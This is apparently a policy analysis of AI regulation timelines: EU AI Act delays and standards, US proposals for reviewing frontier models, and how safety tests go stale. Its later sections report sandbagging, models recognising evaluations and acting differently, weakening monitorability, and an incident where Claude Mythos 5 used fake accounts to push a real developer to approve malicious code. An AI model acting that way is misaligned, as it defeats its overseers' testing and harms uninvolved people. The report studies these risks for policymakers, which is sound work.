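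The second change saves time but could put a known fault into a published standard. A company that followed the faulty standard would still get the presumption of conformity if the Commission cited the standard. The Commission now assesses every requested standard before the public enquiry, which reduces this risk. CEN and CENELEC also stressed that the measures were temporary and that the wider working groups would still see and comment on the drafts.

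Smith reports heated arguments among the experts about working methods, participation and governance, and sees a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. The normal procedure can make a committee deal with objections before publication, as it did for EN 18286 after the draft failed its enquiry.

The European Ombudsman also received a complaint that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish information about the standards committee's members and their interests. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters more when a small group drafts the standards, because each member has more influence.

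The schedule is tight even with the postponement. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, another standard would have to finish its enquiry by mid-March 2027 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules now apply. To give companies six months to use the standard before then, the enquiry would have had to end by mid-September 2026. Skipping the final vote could shorten the process.

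### Two ways to postpone a duty

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It wanted an event-triggered deadline with a backstop date, and some US bills on frontier AI also contain event-triggered duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by a law firm, explains the design. The Commission would first decide whether companies had adequate support, such as standards or common specifications. Its decision would start a countdown of six months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would start on the backstop date:

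```
start date = whichever comes first:
    Commission's decision + 6 months (stand-alone) or 12 months (products)
    2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (products)
```

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a simpler version in June 2026. They dropped the trigger and turned the two backstop dates into fixed dates. The table compares the designs for stand-alone systems, using invented dates for the Commission's decision:

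| Commission confirms support | Start under the proposal | Start under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| 1 May 2027 | 1 Nov 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| 1 Sept 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| Never | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 |

The proposal could have brought the rules into force several months earlier, but only if the standards had been ready in time. If the Commission had confirmed in September 2027 that support was available, the backstop would have cut the six-month preparation period to three months.

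The Commission proposed the trigger so that companies would have to follow the rules only once they had the tools to do so. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The preamble to the new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the new dates to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. When the Council approved the law, Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, promised greater legal certainty, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the EU diplomatic service's website. Kennedys had predicted disputes about how much support the Commission would need to see before it started the countdown, especially if standards covered only some of the requirements. That was the case by October 2026, when the Commission had requested standards in ten areas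 but had cited a standard for only one. Under its own proposal, the Commission would have had to decide whether that was enough, and companies would have had good reason to argue that it wasn't.

Fixed dates were probably the better choice here. Because the standards were running so late, an early start was unlikely, and lawmakers gave up little by removing the trigger. A trigger would be more useful where the support might arrive well before the backstop date.

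But a fixed date provides certainty only if companies believe it will hold, and the EU had just moved one at the last minute. A company that had paid to be ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over one that had waited. Judge Leventhal had worried about this in 1973, when Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on exhaust controls. If standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will probably ask for more time. Under the new law's preamble, the Commission is to have support ready "in due time", but the preamble sets no date and no penalty for failing.

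The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Without the guidelines, some companies would have been unsure whether the rules applied to them even if every standard had arrived in 2025.

### What the delay leaves unregulated

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that some delay might be justified. But in a joint opinion that Kennedys summarises, they warned that movable dates would undermine legal certainty and could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They also asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

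Postponing only the requirements that depended on tests would have been a sensible compromise. A company can keep logs, write technical documentation and tell users what a system is for without an agreed test of accuracy or bias. Under *Chrysler*, American lawmakers could still impose duties of this kind. The EU instead postponed almost all the high-risk requirements together, including those that needed no test. Standards for logging and documentation would still have helped, since companies might otherwise keep records in different forms, but investigators can do more with inconsistent records than with none.

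The data protection bodies were also concerned about systems already on the market. The high-risk rules generally cover these only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The new law makes clear that if a company sells one unit before that date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable, but now it may never have to. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

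The postponement therefore leaves people unprotected for 16 months and can permanently exempt any system launched in that time. Many AI products change so often that they may soon lose the exemption, depending on what authorities count as a significant change. But the rule also gives companies a reason not to improve old systems. Certification of encryption modules created a similar problem, because a corrected version could lose its approved status.

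### General-purpose models: a duty without a named test

The EU took another approach to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2025, the Act has required state-of-the-art evaluations of the most capable ones. Neither the Act nor the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide endorsed by the Commission, names a test that every model must pass. The Code lets developers choose methods suited to the risk, such as benchmarks, human uplift studies, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

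This approach let the EU start without waiting for a committee. It also lets the duty keep up with the technology, since a developer still using a saturated benchmark is no longer using the state of the art. A harmonised standard would have trouble keeping up. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. If it made the request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect around June 2030. Models would probably have saturated any benchmarks it named long before then.

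The disadvantage is that nobody has settled what counts as the state of the art. A developer could run a weak evaluation and argue that no better method was ready, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. Developers also get less protection than under a harmonised standard. They can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the new law's preamble confirms that following a code brings no presumption of conformity.

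A broad duty of this kind therefore depends on a regulator that can judge the evaluations and, if necessary, run its own. Under the high-risk rules, companies rely less on the regulator's judgement if they can follow a detailed standard, but they have to wait for someone to write it.

### How the Commission can test models itself

The postponement delayed the requirements for high-risk systems but left much of the Act in force. The bans on certain harmful uses of AI had applied since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models took effect, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them. Most of the Act's other rules began to apply on the same day, including a requirement to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, although developers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

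The Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can demand access through an API (the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model) or through further technical means, including source code. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these evaluations, which would let it examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) discusses the draft for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

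Access to the weights would let evaluators look for problems they can't find from the model's answers. Uuk gives the example of METR, an independent evaluation group that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed. To solve this, evaluators would need methods for interpreting the weights as well as access to them.

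The draft would also let the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging that could reveal how the evaluation was going. Otherwise the developer could watch the tests and adjust the model to do better on them. A regulator might want this power because of cases like Volkswagen's, whose cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

Uuk supports these powers but finds gaps in the draft. The draft sets no minimum length for an evaluation, doesn't require the Commission to publish the results, and doesn't clearly guarantee access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Evaluators need that version to find out what the model can do if somebody gets around the safeguards, and the released version to judge how well the safeguards work.

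The Commission may also struggle to find qualified evaluators who are independent of the companies they assess. Uuk proposes phasing in stricter independence rules. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from AI developers, because so few other people have the skills, but they would have to give up current ties to the industry. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest involving any developer of general-purpose models in the previous 12 months would be excluded. The EU similarly allowed extra tolerance in its first road emissions tests and tightened the limits later. Uuk's proposal would let testing begin with the people available, but the stricter rule will work only if enough independent evaluators have been trained by 2028.

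## US proposals for reviewing frontier AI models before release

While the EU set dates by which companies must comply, much of the argument in the United States is about how many days a reviewer may examine a frontier model before its developer releases it, and whether the developer can go ahead if the review is late. In December 2026 no federal law required such a review. The government was running a voluntary scheme with secret rules, bills that would go further were in House committees, and AI companies were proposing their own plans.

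### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". By the same date, they also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days.

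Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer. The order rules out mandatory licensing and has no provision for reviews that run late. Submitting a model is voluntary, so the developer can presumably release it at any time.

The length of the window seems to reflect bargaining more than an estimate of how long an evaluation takes. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump refused to sign the earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation.

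Officially, the agencies met the August date. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. But a day later, companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the "current draft" in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. She couldn't establish whether it was finished. By September, CBS News was reporting that the White House had finalised the framework by the beginning of August. Officials most likely had a complete document on time and kept discussing it with the companies.

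Nobody outside the scheme can check whether the benchmark worked by then. Sixty days would be a very short test lag. Regulators specified the replacement crash dummy within eight months of the court ruling, but engineers had already spent years developing it.

OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review around the start of September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The test questions need to stay secret so that models aren't trained on them, but the reason for keeping the scheme's rules secret is less clear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling".

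### The FRONTIER Act's clocks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

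The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and it has no objectivity requirement like the one the crash dummy failed to meet. Its fines are for failing to hire or cooperate with a verifier, so a developer would not break the law just by getting a bad report.

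The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, the second would govern the licensing of verifiers, and the third would define which changes to a model or a plan are large enough to trigger further duties. All three would have to go through public notice and comment, which makes 180 days ambitious. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of that problem by defining "critical safety incidents" itself, but it contains no fallback if the rules are late.

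The bill has several ways of keeping up with the technology:

| What could become outdated | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Rules for developers' safety plans | Under Secretary reviews them at least yearly |
| Size thresholds for models and developers | Under Secretary reviews them at least every two years |
| A verifier's report | Verifier writes a new one at least every six months |
| A verifier's finding that risks are under control | Verifier reports within seven days of deciding it no longer holds |
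| A verifier's methods | Under Secretary revokes the licence if they become obsolete |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary can raise the law's thresholds but not lower them, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

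The other weak point is that the bill sets no schedule for checking whether licensed verifiers' methods are obsolete. An applicant for a licence would have to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and could lose the licence if it fails to do so. That is a much stronger incentive than European regulators had to replace their old emissions test. But verifiers will probably use many of the same methods. If a popular benchmark became saturated, the Under Secretary might have to revoke several licences at once, leaving developers with nobody to hire, and would be tempted to decide that the old methods were still good enough.

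### From enactment to the first report

This timeline assumes that Congress passes the bill on 1 July 2027 and that everybody uses all the time available. The date of the first licence is invented because the bill sets no deadline for it.

| Step | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts the bill | – | 1 July 2027 |
| Under Secretary issues the licensing rules | 180 days | 28 Dec 2027 |
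| Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on work | No deadline | 28 June 2028 |
| Developers hire a verifier | 1 year | 28 June 2029 |
| Verifier submits its first report | 6 months | 28 Dec 2029 |

The first report arrives two and a half years after enactment. More generally:

```
latest first report = enactment + 180 days + licensing time + 1 year + 6 months
                    ≈ enactment + 2 years + licensing time
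```

If licensing took two years, the report could arrive four years after enactment. If no applicant ever qualified, developers would never have to hire a verifier. An event triggers the deadline, and there is no backstop date like the one the European Commission included in its proposal for the high-risk rules.

The trigger could also go off too early. One licensed verifier with room for one client would start the clock for every very large developer. If no other verifiers qualified within the year, the remaining developers would be unable to comply and would risk fines of up to $1 million a day. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers, but its findings wouldn't change the deadline.

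Other duties would start sooner because they don't depend on licensed verifiers. Developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, including the results of their own risk assessments. Within a year of enactment, large developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. The auditor wouldn't need a licence, because checking that a company follows its plan is much easier than judging whether the plan is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

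The July version would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and that clause has no delayed start. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the clause is aimed at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer could be freed from its state duty to publish a safety plan up to a year before the federal one began. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

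### Blocking a model in an emergency

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier couldn't stop a release, and developers wouldn't have to wait for its report. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use.

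A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide. That leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue one by then, the restriction ends, and a second provisional order would have to be based on materially different facts. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new written finding each time, based on the current facts.

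The Secretary can use this power in an emergency without a finished test or published methods, whereas the lack of a crash dummy stopped the airbag rule. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, officials must apply them before issuing a final order. The developer could challenge a final order in court, where a poorly reasoned finding might fail.

### Reviews with a time limit

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The news site MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. The agency would look for abilities that could help carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

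The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, which is nearly the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's approach.

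OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in early June. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, carry out a compulsory evaluation before a model's release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

Anthropic's position has varied. In June it proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. A release can be reversed if the model runs only on the developer's computers, but not once people have downloaded its weights.

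In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

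Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This wait would protect against a risk that reviews before public release can miss, since a company can use a model for its own research long before anyone else sees it. But the wait would be useful only if somebody tested the model during it and it was long enough for the tests. Amodei's "perhaps" suggests he isn't sure how long that is.

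| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block release | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | Developer can release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Release never depended on it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer can release |
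| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody, through the evaluation | Developer can release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Outside evaluators without licences | A court, if the government proves its case | Developer can release unless a court stops it |

The five proposals differ widely on who should test models and who should be able to block them. But under all five, an unfinished review would not by itself keep a model off the market.

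### Missing methods and too few assessors

Khan, in an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that OpenAI's blueprint depends on things that don't exist yet: agreed methods for measuring loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development, and an established profession of certified assessors. She thinks the blueprint compresses several years of work into single sentences. She worries most that Congress could cancel state laws before their replacement is ready, since it could cancel them in a day but could not create the replacement that fast.

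The FRONTIER Act sets no licensing deadline, which is reasonable because Congress can't create competent verifiers by passing a law. The American AI Security Act may be easier to get started because it covers narrower dangers and relies on an agency that already has relevant expertise. Its reviewers would still have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

Evaluators have doubts about the state of their field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is hard to know whether results hold outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she told NPR. In September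 the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such promises could help build a supply of assessors before any law requires their use, but they do not expand what assessors can measure.

Khan doesn't conclude that Congress should wait for all of this. She considers public reporting the easiest duty to start with, because companies already publish safety plans and California and the EU already have formats for them. She also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A licensing system would have few clients, but they release models often, and each review may need rare skills.

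### What happens when the reviewer is late

Khan's other main objection is to what happens if CAISI misses the deadline. If developers can release a model as soon as the time runs out, the review constrains them only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to finish, and so constrains them least when its reviewers are busiest.

Suppose that three developers submit models on the same day, and that the government can review only one at a time, taking 25 days for each (the numbers are invented):

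| Model | Review would finish | With a 30-day limit | With 30 days plus 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 25 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Second | Day 50 | Released on day 30, unreviewed | Reviewed |
| Third | Day 75 | Released on day 30, unreviewed | Released on day 60, unreviewed |

The extension allows enough time for one of the reviews but not the other. The reviewers could rush all three, but they would be more likely to miss something. A queue like this is plausible. In the summer of 2026 the government worked with Anthropic on two models, then with OpenAI before a release on 9 July, and Forlini reports that by 21 July Google had given the government early access to another model. Developers also watch one another's releases, so their submissions may well come in clusters. A company with a worrying model might even prefer to submit it in a busy month, when reviewers would have less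 time for it.

The objection to a review with no time limit is that an agency could keep a product off the market indefinitely without ever deciding that it was dangerous, leaving the developer no decision to appeal. The developer could sue over the delay, but when environmental groups sued EPA over its delay in 1999, the agency still took another ten years to issue its first orders for hormone tests. If Congress had required a completed hormone screen before any pesticide could be sold, EPA's slow validation of the tests would have kept every pesticide off the market for 13 years.

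Officials could also delay a review to punish a company. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". He was talking about the government's role in choosing who gets early access under the June order, but the worry applies at least as much to a review with no deadline.

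The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. In June 2026 the government effectively took two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls, and worked with the company on their security before making them available again. There may have been good security reasons for the controls. But the order's 30-day limit didn't apply to export controls, so developers could not rely on it to know when a model would be back on sale.

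The FRONTIER Act would make 90-day emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out export controls for that purpose. The orders are a compromise between automatic permission and an indefinite veto. The government could hold a model back for as long as the danger lasted, but it would have to justify the restriction again every three months. The orders don't address Khan's concern, a model that nobody has had time to examine, because they cover only models that officials already believe are dangerous.

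The two-year queue for FIPS 140 reviews supports arguments both for and against automatic permission. Permission after 60 days would have let agencies buy almost any encryption module without a completed review, but without it, the queue delayed better encryption as well as bad. The default determines whether the public bears the risk of an untested product or the developer and its customers have to wait, but it can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. For AI, the public's risk depends heavily on what the model can do, so applying the same default to every frontier model seems hard to justify.

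### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The June order was in force, and the government had published neither the framework nor any results.

The FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral on 23 July to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require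 disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

The American AI Security Act was before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's plans were only proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

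Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and would take control in January 2027. Any bill that Congress hadn't passed by then would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

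## How long an AI safety evaluation stays useful

The FRONTIER Act would require a new report from a verifier at least every six months, but advances in models can make a test outdated sooner. In April 2026, no model had ever completed one of the hacking tests used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In May, AISI reported that one had. Lawmakers who require such a test need to know roughly how long its results will stay valid and how useful they will be after that.

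### How quickly models outgrew the tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not safety, but its dates are unusually clear. A model has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released a preview in July 2025 and the full test in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at launch people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So the test took at least eight months to prepare, and a model had a perfect score on one setup eight months after launch.

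AISI's hacking tests lost usefulness faster. In spring 2026 it had two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. AISI had already warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that its ranges would stop distinguishing between the best models as they improved, because the networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

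AISI had also expected slower progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. It isn't clear whether their results reflect a new trend or a single jump.

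The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how long a new test will last. If evaluators measure a task by how long it takes a person:

```
useful life = doubling time × log2(longest task in the test ÷ longest task models can do)
```

Suppose evaluators start work on a test whose longest task is four times as long as anything models can do. Models will reach that length after two doublings, which is 16 months on AISI's first estimate and 9.4 on its second. If building and validating the test takes eight months, evaluators can use it for eight months in the first case and about six weeks in the second. Making the longest task twice as long adds only one doubling time to that period, and evaluators have to find skilled people to do the task and time them.

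METR, the evaluation group that tested OpenAI's o3, had to lengthen its tasks for this reason. It measures how well models work on their own by the length of task they complete half the time. For the best models, that length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR had so little data on long tasks that the upper end of its estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

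METR first published its time-horizon measure in March 2025. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new trend at about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. The old test had therefore become weak at the top of its range within a year and had made progress look slower than it was.

Biology tests have also needed revision. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse published ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. By 2025 OpenAI was testing o3 with a modified version that replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites this example and points out that developers must document such changes well for outsiders to follow them. Strictly speaking, the modified test is a new one and needs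 its own validation.

Sometimes a developer has no harder test ready. Anthropic tests whether its models could speed up AI research, because a large speed-up could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, quotes a reader of one Anthropic system card who noted that all of these tests were close to saturation. The card also gave employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them. Anthropic used a staff survey again in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought the report's argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up short of full automation.

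### What a saturated test can still show

A test can be saturated well below a score of 100% if the best models all score about the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Age was a poor guide to saturation, since 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. A law that retired tests only after five years would leave many saturated ones in force.

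A safety test can lose its main use before it is saturated. While no model could complete Cooling Tower, a failure supported the argument that the model lacked the ability, provided that the testers had tried hard enough to elicit it. The newer Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten attempts, so that argument can no longer be made for it, even though the test can still measure improvement from 30% to 100%.

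Once every new model completes the cyber range, a model that can break into only an undefended network gets the same result as one that could break into a well-defended bank. The test can't rule out the stronger ability because it includes no tasks that require it.

A saturated test can still show that a capability is present. A model that completes the range can attack a network of that kind, and a regulator could reasonably demand safeguards on that evidence alone. The main exception is a test whose answers have leaked into the training data. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. An honest developer could not name a result on a saturated test that would rule the capability out.

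### The same model with better tools, or a newer version

An evaluation covers a model together with the software, instructions and computing budget the testers gave it. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by almost 30 points because the setups differed. In AISI's cyber evaluation, results kept improving up to a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and seemed likely to improve further with more. A safety result from a test with a small budget may therefore not hold for an attacker with a larger one.

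Outsiders can also improve a model's scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, after the developer has finished testing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding may call for new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. A rule that requires a new evaluation only when the developer changes the model would not cover such improvements.

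Developers do change their models. The Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower had the same name as the version from a month earlier, but the earlier result no longer described it. Encryption certificates name the exact version to avoid this confusion, and STREAM recommends that AI developers do the same. Naming the version doesn't settle how large a change should require a new test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This would catch some changes that no test before release could have covered.

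### Tests that a model recognises

A test can also lose its value because the model can detect that it is being tested. AISI has been tracking this as part of its work on monitoring. Since May 2026, it has used its pre-release tests of frontier models to measure the properties that let a monitor, usually another AI model, catch an agent misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

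AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure counts cases where the model raised the possibility, whether or not it was sure of it or acted on it. To find out whether a model can tell tests from ordinary work, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work.

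Anthropic's own measure comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An AI investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed transcripts of its tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, but that figure counted something else, so the three measures can't be combined into a trend.

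Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to discount a good result. If test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, at most the other 57% show how the model behaves when it isn't reacting to a test, and those may not be typical.

During a cyber evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated, but that the two disagree about why. Either better training or a better ability to recognise the evaluation could explain the improvement, and a regulator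 could not tell which from the scores alone.

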